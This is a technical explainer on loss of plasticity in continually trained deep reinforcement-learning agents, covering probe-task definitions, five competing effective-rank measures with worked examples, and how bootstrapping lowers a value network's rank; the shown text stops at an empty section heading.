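# Loss of plasticity in continually trained reinforcement-learning agents and the collapse of effective rank

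## What it means for a reinforcement-learning agent to lose plasticity

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in the weights of a neural network. Loss of plasticity is a decline in that network's ability to learn more. The network may still do its current task well, but it fits something new more slowly, or less closely, than a newly initialised network of the same architecture (a *fresh network*) would with the same amount of training.

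*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained on a fixed, repeating cycle of ten Atari games, starting with Alien and spending 20 million frames on each visit. The agent was Rainbow, a highly tuned system that does well on single Atari games. It did worse on later visits to Alien than on the first, and ended up scoring below what a fresh network achieves in its first 20 million frames, so resetting its weights at every switch would have worked better. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the decline, because an agent that had forgotten everything between visits would be expected to do as well as it did the first time.

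In such agents, the effective rank of the network's features, roughly the number of independent directions that its last hidden layer uses, also often falls during training. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey a literature in which low rank and poor performance repeatedly occur together. It is harder to establish whether low rank causes the poor learning, and nobody can do so without an exact definition of "plasticity".

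### How a value-based agent learns

At each step the agent observes a state *s* (in Atari, usually the last four frames), picks an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to the next state *s′*. It aims to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The action value *Q(s, a)* is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on.

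A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates these values with a neural network. The layers through the last hidden one turn a state *s* into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(s). A final linear layer then computes the value of each action *a* as *Q(s, a) = φ(s) · wₐ*, where *wₐ* is the vector of weights for that action. Two states with identical features therefore get the same value for any given action.

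Nobody hands the agent the true values to learn from. Instead, DQN nudges *Q(s, a)* towards the temporal-difference target

*r + γ maxₐ′ Q̄(s′, a′)*,

which is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate of what comes next. Training on targets that contain one's own predictions is *bootstrapping*. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate for the next state is 5: the target is 5.5. If training later raises that estimate to 8, the target for the very same transition becomes 8.2, although nothing in the game has changed.

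DQN reduces this instability with a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores recent transitions, and each update uses a random sample from it, which makes the training data a bit more like a fixed, shuffled dataset. The target network, *Q̄* in the formula, is a copy of the network with older weights. It computes the targets and is updated only periodically.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a network that outputs action probabilities, and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a learned value estimate. It uses only data that its recent policy has gathered. It also clips its objective to limit how much a single update can change the policy (Juliani and Ash, 2024, *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

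### Inputs and targets move even within one task

None of these devices makes the learning problem stationary. As the policy improves, the agent reaches new states, so the inputs change. Bootstrapping also changes the targets, even when the input distribution is fixed. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, isolated this second effect with a toy environment made from an image-classification dataset. The agent sees an image, earns a reward for naming its class, and then moves to a random new image regardless of its answer. The input distribution therefore never changes, but the targets shift every 1,000 steps, when the target network is updated. The networks still lost plasticity in this environment.

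In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) made the same point in the opposite way, by removing bootstrapping. They trained an agent on a single Atari game, Up n Down, for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy they built a supervised dataset of states and measured returns, then trained a network on these datasets in order. A network that kept its weights from one dataset to the next took longer and longer to reduce its error, while a network that started afresh each time did not. The drift in the data as one agent improved at one game was enough to slow learning.

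*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO's performance also collapsed on a simulated walking ant, even when the floor's friction stayed constant.

A sequence of tasks adds to the non-stationarity already present in reinforcement learning. Switching games changes the images, the dynamics and often the scale of the rewards all at once. These changes come on top of policy shifts, which *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) lists as a separate source of non-stationarity. Abruptness also seems to matter, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports a milder loss of plasticity when the environment changes gradually.

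### Measuring plasticity with probe tasks

An agent's training error is a poor measure of its plasticity. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) describes a network that can only output zero. In a game with very rare rewards, almost every target is 0 + γ · 0 = 0, so this network has almost no error from the start but is useless for improving the policy. The paper also compares two networks that output zero everywhere, one because its final-layer weights are zero and the other because its hidden units are stuck at zero. The first will adapt to new targets far more easily. Plasticity is a property of the weights, so it can't be determined from a network's current outputs or error.

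Hence the probe task, an artificial fitting problem for a copy of the network. In the definition that Lyle and colleagues gave in 2023, θₜ stands for the agent's weights at time *t*, and ℓ for the loss on a probe task drawn at random from some family. An optimiser trains a copy of the network on the probe for a fixed number of steps and arrives at weights θₜ*. Plasticity is then

*P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)]*,

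where E averages over probe tasks and *b* is a baseline loss, for instance the variance of the targets, which is what a network would score by predicting their mean for every input. Loss of plasticity over a training run is *P(θₜ) − P(θ₀)*, the change since initialisation. The sign takes some getting used to: a network that has lost plasticity gets a negative number.

In one experiment, researchers paused a DQN agent every 5,000 steps, trained copies of it on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, logged the final losses, and resumed the original run. The inputs came from the agent's experience. The targets were *a + sin(10⁵ f(x))*, where *f* is another randomly initialised network. The large multiplier makes the sine vary so quickly that similar inputs get practically unrelated targets, so the agent's knowledge of the game doesn't help. The offset *a* is the agent's current mean prediction.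 Without it, the targets would be centred on zero, which would favour a fresh network, whose outputs start near zero, over a trained agent, whose value estimates have drifted away from zero.

The step budget is part of the definition. In the learning curves that Lyle and colleagues plotted, the loss for later checkpoints fell more slowly rather than levelling off at a higher value, so a much larger budget would presumably shrink the measured gap. As they concede, a different family of target functions might also give different numbers.

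Their 2022 paper had used a simpler related measure, *target-fitting capacity*, which is the expected squared error that remains after training from the current weights on randomly generated targets, with no baseline subtracted. Because it measures error, a higher value means less capacity. In most games, later checkpoints of three Atari agents were modestly worse at fitting random targets when given 50,000 training steps.

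Klein and colleagues give a more general definition that covers both. A network has lost plasticity if, after training on tasks 1 to *T* in sequence, its loss on task *T* is higher than the loss a fresh network reaches on that task with the same optimiser. The training sequence may include interventions such as partial resets. Task *T* can be either a probe or a real task.

An example with invented losses on three probe tasks, with *b* = 0.50:

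| | Fresh network | Same network after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss left on each probe | 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.17, 0.23, 0.20 |
| Mean loss left (target-fitting capacity) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Plasticity, 0.50 minus mean loss | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The loss of plasticity is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 under the 2023 definition and 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 under the survey's. Raising *b* to 0.80 would increase both plasticity scores by 0.30 without changing the difference.

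*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) modifies the probe. The targets are the network's current prediction *for each input* plus the sine of a random angle, and the score is the fraction of the starting loss that training removes. Every network then starts at a loss of about 0.5, and the two networks in the table would score 0.90 and 0.60. Under the older probe, a value network whose predictions vary a lot between states has to flatten them first. If their variance were 4, it would start at a loss of about 4.5. The older probe therefore measures unlearning as well as learning. The newer version is cleaner for comparing checkpoints, but an agent that switches games does have to overwrite its old values, so the older one is arguably closer to the real problem.

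### What else can look like lost plasticity

**Forgetting.** Catastrophic forgetting is a drop in performance on an old task after training on a new one. It concerns what a system can no longer do, as *Physical AI* (2026) puts it, whereas loss of plasticity concerns what it can no longer learn. Researchers can detect forgetting by testing the agent on the old task with no further training, and lost plasticity by letting the agent train and comparing its progress with a fresh network's. An agent that resets its weights at every task switch forgets everything but keeps its full plasticity, while an agent with frozen weights forgets nothing but cannot learn. In the Atari cycle, a low score at the start of a return visit is forgetting, but a failure to climb back to the first-visit level is more than forgetting. Abbas and colleagues suspect that Rainbow suffered from both forgetting and loss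 of plasticity.

An agent can also stop improving because it explores poorly and never encounters the experience it needs. Nikishin and colleagues devised a test for this called *plasticity injection*. Partway through training, they freeze the network's final layers and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set. They train one copy, freeze the other, and subtract the frozen copy's output. The two copies cancel exactly at first, so the agent's predictions don't change, and the number of trainable weights stays the same. If the agent then improves, the network's ability to learn was probably what held it back. The agent had stalled in both Phoenix and Assault. Injection doubled its final score in Phoenix but had no effect in Assault, where the game enters a phase at around 2,800 points that requires an action with no earlier use, and the agent wasn't trying it. These results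 are only suggestive because each game was run with three random seeds, and Nikishin and colleagues call lost plasticity their best interpretation.

In PPO, loss of plasticity is harder to separate from loss of exploration. When actions are continuous, PPO commonly explores by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, under mild conditions, the size of the gradients and the sharpest curvature of the loss both grow without limit as σ shrinks to zero. Other researchers have proposed both quantities as causes of plasticity loss, so an agent that has only stopped exploring can show the internal symptoms of lost plasticity. This complicates work such as *AltNet* (2025), which uses performance as a proxy for plasticity.

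Diverging value estimates can also ruin performance, so Bordne and Biedenkapp logged the largest predicted value alongside their probe. Their baseline agent's value estimates diverged on a four-legged running task with noisy observations, but not on a humanoid walking task. They treat such divergence as one cause of severe plasticity loss, so the measurement here serves more to identify a mechanism than to rule out a competing explanation for poor performance.

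Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a particular later task harder to learn. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained simulated robot arms on sweep-into, then push-wall, then window-close. Agents trained from scratch learn push-wall and window-close almost perfectly. After sweep-into, they failed push-wall completely but then did much better on window-close. A network with a general inability to learn should not recover on the third task. Changing the preceding task while keeping the amount of training the same helps tell the two problems apart. Negative transfer depends on which tasks are paired, while a general loss of plasticity should also show up on random probe targets that resemble neither task. The survey's definition doesn't distinguish between them, so it counts the push-wall failure as loss of plasticity because agents did worse after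 sweep-into than from scratch.

**Loss of generalisation after warm-starting.** Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It fitted the training images as well as a network trained from scratch, but classified 51.7 percent of unseen images correctly, compared with 56.2 percent for the fresh network. This report uses "loss of plasticity" in a stricter sense, for a network that struggles to fit even its training data. Comparing training error with test error distinguishes the two problems. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, count both as plasticity loss, calling the two abilities trainability and generalizability. They found that methods which protect trainability did not improve generalizability in warm-started image classifiers.

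Many reinforcement-learning environments have no natural split into training and test data, which is one reason Lyle and colleagues define plasticity by how well an agent can fit its training targets. Where a split does exist, an agent can fail both to fit the training data and to generalize to the test data. Juliani and Ash gave PPO agents 100 new gridworld mazes each round, always from the same distribution. Agents that kept their weights came to perform worse on these training mazes than agents whose weights were reset each round.

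## How effective rank is measured

Effective rank counts how many directions a network's features use to a meaningful degree. Researchers define "a meaningful degree" with at least five different formulas, all of which start from the same table of numbers. For the same features, one formula can give 497 and another 1.

### From a batch of states to singular values

The feature matrix Φ contains the feature vectors φ(s) of a batch of *n* states as its rows. It has *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the number of units in the last hidden layer. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) instead use one row per state-action pair.

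The rows are *n* points in a *d*-dimensional space, and the singular values of Φ describe the shape of that cloud of points. Find the direction *v₁* along which the points' squared coordinates have the largest possible sum. The square root of that sum is the first singular value, σ₁. Then find the best direction perpendicular to *v₁*, which gives σ₂, and continue until no directions remain. In symbols,

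*σᵢ² = Σₛ (φ(s) · vᵢ)²*,

where the sum runs over the states in the batch. The full list, from largest to smallest, is the *spectrum*.

Suppose there are two states and two features. If the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and each state has its own direction. If both vectors are (1, 0), the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the network cannot distinguish the states. Kumar and colleagues call this *aliasing*.

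The ordinary, or exact, rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless for a trained network because real features contain small differences in almost every direction. If the two merged states shift to (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), the singular values become 1.41 and 0.014, and the exact rank rises from 1 to 2 although the states are still nearly identical. Numerical software ignores singular values that could be rounding error, but its cut-off is tiny. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) gives PyTorch's rule, under which the cut-off for a batch of 1,000 states is about 0.012 percent of the largest singular value.

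### Five ways to count directions

Kumar and colleagues add up the singular values, starting with the largest, until they reach 99 percent of the total:

The effective rank of a feature matrix Φ is the smallest number k such that its k largest singular values make up at least 99% of the sum of all its singular values: *srank(Φ) = min { k : (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ }*, where σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_d are the singular values of Φ and *δ = 0.01*.

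If the singular values of a 512-unit layer were all equal, its srank would be 507. In agents that learned Atari games from a fixed dataset, srank often ended up between 20 and 100.

Moalla and colleagues prefer to square the singular values first:

*PCA-style rank = min { k : (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) > 1 − δ }*, again with *δ = 0.01*.

The squared version takes its name from principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions that account for most of its variance. Squaring gives small singular values much less influence. A direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest counts a tenth as much as the top direction in srank's sum, but only a hundredth as much in the squared sum. Kumar and colleagues cite *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) for the unsquared version, and Moalla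 and colleagues cite the same paper for the squared one.

Both counts need a threshold and can only take whole-number values. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a measure that changes smoothly, because numerical methods such as gradient descent cannot minimise a whole number. They treat the spectrum as a probability distribution, with each direction's share being *pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)*, and take the exponential of its entropy:

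*entropy rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)*.

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. For *k* equal shares it is ln *k*, so taking the exponential gives *k*. With unequal shares, the result lies between 1 and the exact rank. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial on such indices describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference from exact rank with a four-by-four matrix whose entries depend on a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, both ranks are 4. Putting ρ = 0.9 into their formula gives an entropy rank of about 1.49, while the exact rank is still 4.

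These three measures ignore the overall size of the features, because multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. In their 2022 paper, Lyle and colleagues wanted a measure that would register features shrinking towards zero. They count the singular values above a fixed cut-off ε:

*fixed-cut-off count = number of i with σᵢ / √n > ε*.

The singular values are divided by √*n* because they grow with batch size. With this scaling, the count converges as *n* increases, for almost any choice of ε. Lyle and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and interpreted the count as a measure of how easily the agent could tell states apart by changing only its final layer.

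The last measure, stable rank, compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

*stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / σ₁²*.

*ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on estimating depth from images, also defines its stable rank using singular values relative to the largest, and notes that it never exceeds the entropy rank. This holds for the formula above. The ratios σᵢ/σ₁ sum to 1/p₁, and since each ratio is at most 1, squaring them cannot increase the sum, so the stable rank is at most 1/p₁. The entropy rank is at least 1/p₁ because it is a weighted geometric average of the numbers 1/pᵢ, of which 1/p₁ is the smallest.

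### The same features, five answers

Suppose that 100 states give singular values of 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1.

- The sum is 12.6, and 99 percent of it is 12.474. The first two values add up to 12 and the first three to 12.5, so srank is 3.
- The squares are 100, 4, 0.25 and 0.01, which sum to 104.26. The first two make up 99.75 percent, so the PCA-style rank is 2.
- The shares are about 0.794, 0.159, 0.040 and 0.008. Their entropy is 0.642, and exp(0.642) is about 1.90.
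- The stable rank is 104.26/100, or about 1.04.
- Dividing by √100 gives 1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.02, the fixed-cut-off count is 3.

If every feature shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the first four measures stay the same, but the largest rescaled singular value becomes 0.01, so the fixed-cut-off count falls to 0.

The last column of the table shows a different spectrum, from 1,000 states and 512 features, with one singular value of 10 and the other 511 equal to 0.01.

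| Measure | 10, 2, 0.5, 0.1 | Same, shrunk a hundredfold | One 10 and 511 values of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| srank | 3 | 3 | 497 |
| PCA-style rank | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy rank | 1.90 | 1.90 | 15.6 |
| Stable rank | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-cut-off count (0.02) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The srank of 497 comes from a long tail of directions, each a thousand times weaker than the first. Together they make up a third of the sum of the singular values, so srank counts nearly all of them. Squaring the singular values first reduces the tail's share of the sum to almost nothing. A fall in srank can therefore mean that an agent has lost important directions, or only that its weak directions have become weaker.

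A very low srank is also ambiguous. An srank of 1 can mean that the network uses one direction or that every unit is dead, because the code that Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used, printed in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, returns 1 for a matrix of zeros. The entropy rank is undefined for such a matrix. Lyle and colleagues analysed an idealised agent that receives no reward and found that its features shrink to zero. The count that they use then falls to 0, but srank falls only to 1, because the directions shrink at different speeds and the slowest comes to dominate the sum.

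Papers also use the same name for different measures. Kumar, Gulcehre, Klein and their respective colleagues all use "effective rank" for srank, and the survey by Klein and colleagues describes srank as a share of total variance, although its formula doesn't square the singular values. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library for plasticity research, uses "effective rank" for the entropy rank and "stable rank" for srank. A reported "stable rank" for the third spectrum in the table could therefore be 497 or 1.00. "Feature rank" refers to the fixed-cut-off count in Lyle and colleagues, the PCA-style rank in Moalla and colleagues, and the entropy rank in *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of walking robots.

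The measures often rise and fall together. Moalla and colleagues tracked srank, the entropy rank, the PCA-style rank, the fixed-cut-off count and PyTorch's rank in PPO agents that were learning Atari games and simulated robot control. Averaged over runs, the correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The PCA-style and entropy ranks moved together closely, as did the fixed-cut-off count and PyTorch's rank. Srank tracked the first pair more closely in robot-control networks with tanh units, and the second in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If a paper reports that rank fell to 30, another measure would probably also show a fall, but probably not to the same value.

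### Choices that change the number

Most papers measure effective rank at the last hidden layer, because the final layer can only combine the features that layer provides. Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks with 2, 8 and 16 layers on three small control problems and found that, by the end of training, rank was steadily lower in higher layers. The measured rank also depends on whether the features are recorded before or after the activation function. A dead ReLU unit may receive inputs that vary between −5 and −1, which add to the rank before the activation, but it outputs only zeros. Tommaselli and colleagues describe their features as pre-activation in the main text and as the inputs to the final layer in the appendix, which are different matrices for their plain networks.

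Agents trained with algorithms such as PPO often have separate policy and value networks, whose ranks can differ. Researchers also apply the same formulas to matrices such as the network's weights, the neural tangent kernel (which describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs for others) and the Hessian (the second derivatives of the loss). Those ranks aren't interchangeable with the rank of the features.

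No measure of effective rank can exceed the smaller of *n*, the number of states, and *d*, the width of the layer, so a batch of 64 states caps the rank at 64 even if the layer has 512 units. Gulcehre and colleagues used 512 states, equal to the width of their Atari layer. Lyle and colleagues used 1,000, 5,000 or 50,000, depending on the experiment. Small batches are riskiest for srank because it depends on weak directions that may show up in only a few states.

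The fixed-cut-off count also needs the division by √n. Lyle and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe measuring 57 Atari games with 50,000 states each. If they omitted it, their cut-off of 0.01 was about 224 (√50,000) times more lenient than the formula implies.

Kumar and colleagues measure rank on states drawn from the training dataset or the replay buffer, and Moalla and colleagues use states from the current policy's own play. Either way, the states change as the agent does. An agent that reaches new parts of a game supplies more varied inputs, which can raise the measured rank even if its weights stay the same. An agent whose policy has broken down may see the same few screens repeatedly, which can lower the measured rank. Lyle and colleagues noted that their agents were presumably seeing more varied states over time, but the rank still fell in most games after the first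 checkpoint. Their result is more convincing because the change in data should have raised the rank.

A fixed pool of states removes this problem, but a pool collected at the start of training poorly represents the states that the agent now needs to tell apart.

**Centring.** Variance is measured around the mean, but the formulas above measure distance from zero. Moalla and colleagues describe recovering 99 percent of the variance but don't state that they subtract the mean feature vector first. Subtracting it can make a large difference for ReLU features, which are never negative and so have a mean well away from zero. Suppose a matrix of 100 centred feature vectors has four nonzero singular values, each equal to 2, which gives a stable rank of 4. Adding the same vector to every row, with length 1 and perpendicular to those four directions, creates a fifth singular value of 1 × √100 = 10.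 The stable rank drops to 1.16 and srank rises from 4 to 5, although the differences between states are unchanged.

Shrinking all features equally doesn't change most measures of effective rank, but rescaling only some features can change them. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. If two perpendicular feature columns have lengths 10 and 1, rescaling the second in this way raises the stable rank from 1.01 to 2. Effective rank therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

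Tommaselli and colleagues encountered a related problem with the entropy rank of a different matrix, the derivatives of a robot's actions with respect to its observations. They compared states in which at most one of the robot's four feet was on the ground with states in which at least three were. With standardised observations, the rank was higher in the first group by 1.36 for networks with the SimBa design and by 0.11 for plain networks. With observations in raw units, the gaps were 0.30 and −0.08, and the difference between the designs was no longer statistically significant.

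An srank of 60 is nearly the maximum in the 64-unit layers that Moalla and colleagues used for robot control, but low in their 512-unit Atari layers. Dividing srank by layer width makes the two easier to compare, though a wide layer may not need all its directions. A layer's rank also depends on the layers before it. When Gulcehre and colleagues narrowed the middle layer of a small network, the rank of the following layer collapsed faster.

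In the same study, switching offline Atari agents from ReLU to tanh raised the final srank by about 67. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 reduced it by about 54. Effects of that size could easily hide the difference an experimenter is looking for.

Even a comparison between two architectures may not carry over from one environment to another. Tommaselli and colleagues trained the smallest SimBa network and the smallest plain network to control a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot. On their standard flat-terrain task, the entropy ranks were 60.6 for SimBa and 35.0 for the plain network. In a second environment, built to prepare policies for the physical robot, the order reversed, with 12.7 for SimBa and 23.0 for the plain network. The second pair comes from a single run of each network, so the exact gap means little.

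### Comparing two checkpoints

The following procedure avoids most of these problems when both checkpoints come from the same architecture.

1. Build a fixed pool of states from several stages of training, with equal numbers from each stage. Make it several times larger than the width of the layer.
2. Run the pool through both checkpoints and through a fresh network, and record the inputs to the final layer.
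3. Save the whole spectrum for each network. Anyone can then compute any of the measures later.
4. Report at least one measure that ignores scale, such as the entropy rank, and the fixed-cut-off count, which doesn't. If only the second one falls, the features have shrunk without becoming more concentrated.
5. Repeat the calculation with the mean feature vector subtracted.
6. Repeat it on several random subsets of equal size, and on several training runs. The spread between subsets shows how much of a difference could come from sampling states, and the spread between runs how much could come from chance in training.
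7. Measure each checkpoint on its own recent states as well. If the rank falls there but not on the fixed pool, the likelier explanation is that the agent is seeing less varied states.

The starting checkpoint must also be chosen carefully. Gulcehre and colleagues saw srank drop to a single digit within a handful of updates and then rise again as their agents learned. A later checkpoint could therefore have a lower rank than the initial network but a higher rank than the network had after its first few updates.

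Even a careful measurement of effective rank can't determine whether the surviving directions are useful. Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of passes that PPO makes over each batch of experience, a change known to destabilise it. The entropy rank of the SimBa networks' features rose by roughly 25 percent, but their reward for walking did not improve. Establishing whether rank predicts performance more generally would require evidence from many more agents, but a higher rank needn't help, because it is calculated only from the singular values, which contain no information about which states each direction separates.

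Two networks with the same effective rank can differ in how well they fit a new task. For example, suppose each network has a single feature, which takes the values 1, 0, 0 across three states in the first network and 0, 1, 0 in the second. Each has one singular value, equal to 1, so all five measures give both networks a rank of 1. If a new task assigns the states the values 1, 0, 0, the first network can fit them perfectly by adjusting its final weight, while the second can do no better than predicting 0 for every state unless its feature changes.

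## How training on its own predictions lowers a value network's rank

The claim that bootstrapping lowers effective rank dates to 2020, when Kumar and colleagues tracked srank in value networks during training. They called the fall *implicit under-parameterization*, because a network with 512 features comes to behave like a much smaller one even though it keeps all its weights. In their explanation, gradient descent tends toward low-rank solutions, and a network that learns from its own earlier outputs carries the effects of that tendency from one round of training to the next.

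### Where the rank fell

Their clearest results come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed log of another agent's play. The log for each Atari game held 2.5 million transitions. After an initial learning period, srank dropped steeply, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512. A log four times as large didn't prevent the collapse. Conservative Q-learning didn't prevent it either, although it is designed to handle the mismatch between the logged behaviour and the agent's learned policy, so that mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause.

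Online agents gather their own data, and DQN normally takes one gradient step for every four game steps. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps per game step, the rank collapsed earlier and the agents scored worse. This is partly expected, because an agent that trains eight times as much per game step reaches any late stage of training sooner. But after equal numbers of gradient steps, the agents that reused their data more still had the lower rank in four of five games.

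However, with soft actor-critic, which also bootstraps, more gradient steps raised the rank in three simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), and the agents did well. In Ant, a more complex task, both rank and performance fell.

In the same study, the researchers measured how well a linear layer on top of the agent's features could fit the optimal values in a maze of 256 cells, which was small enough to compute those values exactly. The error rose as the rank fell, and by the end of training the features could not represent the optimal values at all. In another version, each cell had its own separate input, which made the network less likely to confuse cells. Srank then ended only about five below that of a network trained directly on the optimal values, and the fitting error fell.

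### Controls that isolate bootstrapping

As a value network trains, its weights carry traces of old targets, its policy shifts, and its targets contain its own predictions. Kumar and colleagues removed these factors one or two at a time. Two of their controls replace the bootstrapped target, one with exact values and the other with the *Monte Carlo return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the log.

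| Change to training | What it removes | What srank did |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise the network at every fitting round (maze) | Weights left over from earlier targets | Still collapsed |
| Evaluate one fixed policy (Atari) | Changes in the policy | Still fell |
| Fit Monte Carlo returns (Atari) | Bootstrapping | Rose, then levelled off |
| Fit the exact values of the current policy (maze) | Bootstrapping, while the policy still changes | Did not fall much, and rose with more training |

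The Monte Carlo control removes bootstrapping but also changes the targets in two other ways. Logged returns stay fixed throughout training, whereas bootstrapped targets move. Logged returns are also noisy, so two similar states can have quite different returns, which may lead a network to keep their representations distinct. The exact-value control avoids both problems because its targets move with the policy and contain no noise, but it covers only the maze.

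A network re-initialised with random weights at the start of each round begins that round as plastic as a new network. Its rank still collapsed by the end of the round, so the cause must have come through the targets. A low-rank checkpoint therefore need not have come from weights that were already hard to train.

### What repeated fitting does to rewards

To explain the fall in rank, Kumar and colleagues first replaced the network with kernel regression, which can be solved exactly. Kernel regression fits a function to its targets while penalising functions that vary sharply between similar inputs. A very wide network trained for a few small gradient steps behaves roughly like this, with the neural tangent kernel defining which inputs count as similar. Their analysis keeps the policy and dataset fixed.

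1. Put the values of all state-action pairs in the dataset into a vector *Q*. After round *k*, the next targets are *y = R + γPQₖ*, where *R* holds the rewards and *P* the transition probabilities under the policy.
2. Fitting these targets gives *Qₖ₊₁ = Ay*, with *A = G(cI + G)⁻¹*. The matrix *G* records how similar each pair of inputs is, *c* is the strength of the penalty, and *I* is the identity matrix. If *G* multiplies some pattern of values by *g*, then *A* multiplies it by *g/(g + c)*. With *c* = 1, a smooth pattern with *g* = 9 keeps 90 percent of its size, but a jagged one with *g* = 0.25 keeps only 20 percent.
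3. Start from *Q₀ = 0*. The first fit gives *Q₁ = AR*. The second gives *Q₂ = A(R + γPAR) = A(I + S)R*, where *S* is short for *γPA*. The third gives *Q₃ = A(I + S + S²)R*.
4. After *k* rounds, *Qₖ = AMₖR*, where *Mₖ = I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹*.
5. If *S* multiplies a pattern by *λ*, then *Mₖ* multiplies it by *1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ)*.

A pattern with a large *λ* goes on gaining from each new term, while one with a small *λ* soon stops. Suppose that *S* is symmetric and has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3. The singular values of *Mₖ* are then:

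| Terms in the sum | From λ = 0.9 | From λ = 0.3 | Smaller divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.43 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 10 | 1.43 | 0.14 |

When *S* is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as here, the ratio falls in every round. The theorem also covers normal matrices, whose singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues, but for these it guarantees a decline only along a certain infinite sequence of rounds, and the rank can rise in between. (The printed theorem adds that the ratio never exceeds the corresponding ratio in *S*, which is 0.33 here. The example breaks that bound until the sixth term, but the decline doesn't depend on it.)

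The ratio tends to 0.14 rather than zero because every round adds the rewards again, through the *I* in the sum. A learner that trained only on its own outputs would shrink the two patterns to 0.9ᵏ and 0.3ᵏ of their original size, and their ratio would tend to zero. With rewards, the weaker pattern still makes up 12.5 percent of the sum of the singular values in the limit, so srank stays at 2 throughout.

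Srank also has a lower bound in larger cases. If the eigenvalues of *S* lie between 0 and 0.99, the singular values of *Mₖ* always lie between 1 and 100. The lowest possible srank is then just under half the number of directions, reached when that many singular values are 100 and the rest are 1. The theorem establishes a decline, but not one as large as a drop to 20 directions out of 512.

It also concerns *Mₖ*, which appears in the map from rewards to values, rather than a feature matrix. Kernel regression has no hidden layer with features to measure. Kumar and colleagues treat the feature matrix as the practical counterpart of *Mₖ* and point to similar downward trends in experiments, which is reasonable but isn't a proof about features.

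Some of the narrowing is already present in the true values. For example, suppose an agent has two states, and at each step it stays put with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. If γ is 0.9 and every fit is perfect, so that *A = I*, then *S* has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3. A reward of 1 in both states gives each a true value of 10, while rewards of 1 and −1 give true values of 1.43 and −1.43. Any correct method ends up with these values, and therefore with the ratio of 0.14 between 1.43 and 10.

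Bootstrapping compounds the errors of imperfect fits. Suppose each fit preserves the average of the two values but halves the difference between them. One fit to the true values gives a difference of 0.71 instead of 1.43. A bootstrapping learner halves the difference in its targets each round, so the learned difference settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.15), or 0.59. The extra loss is modest here because the states mix quickly. If the difference persisted longer, so that *γP* multiplied it by 0.9 instead of 0.3, the true difference would be 10. A single fit would give 5, and bootstrapping would give only 0.91.

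### Large singular values grow faster

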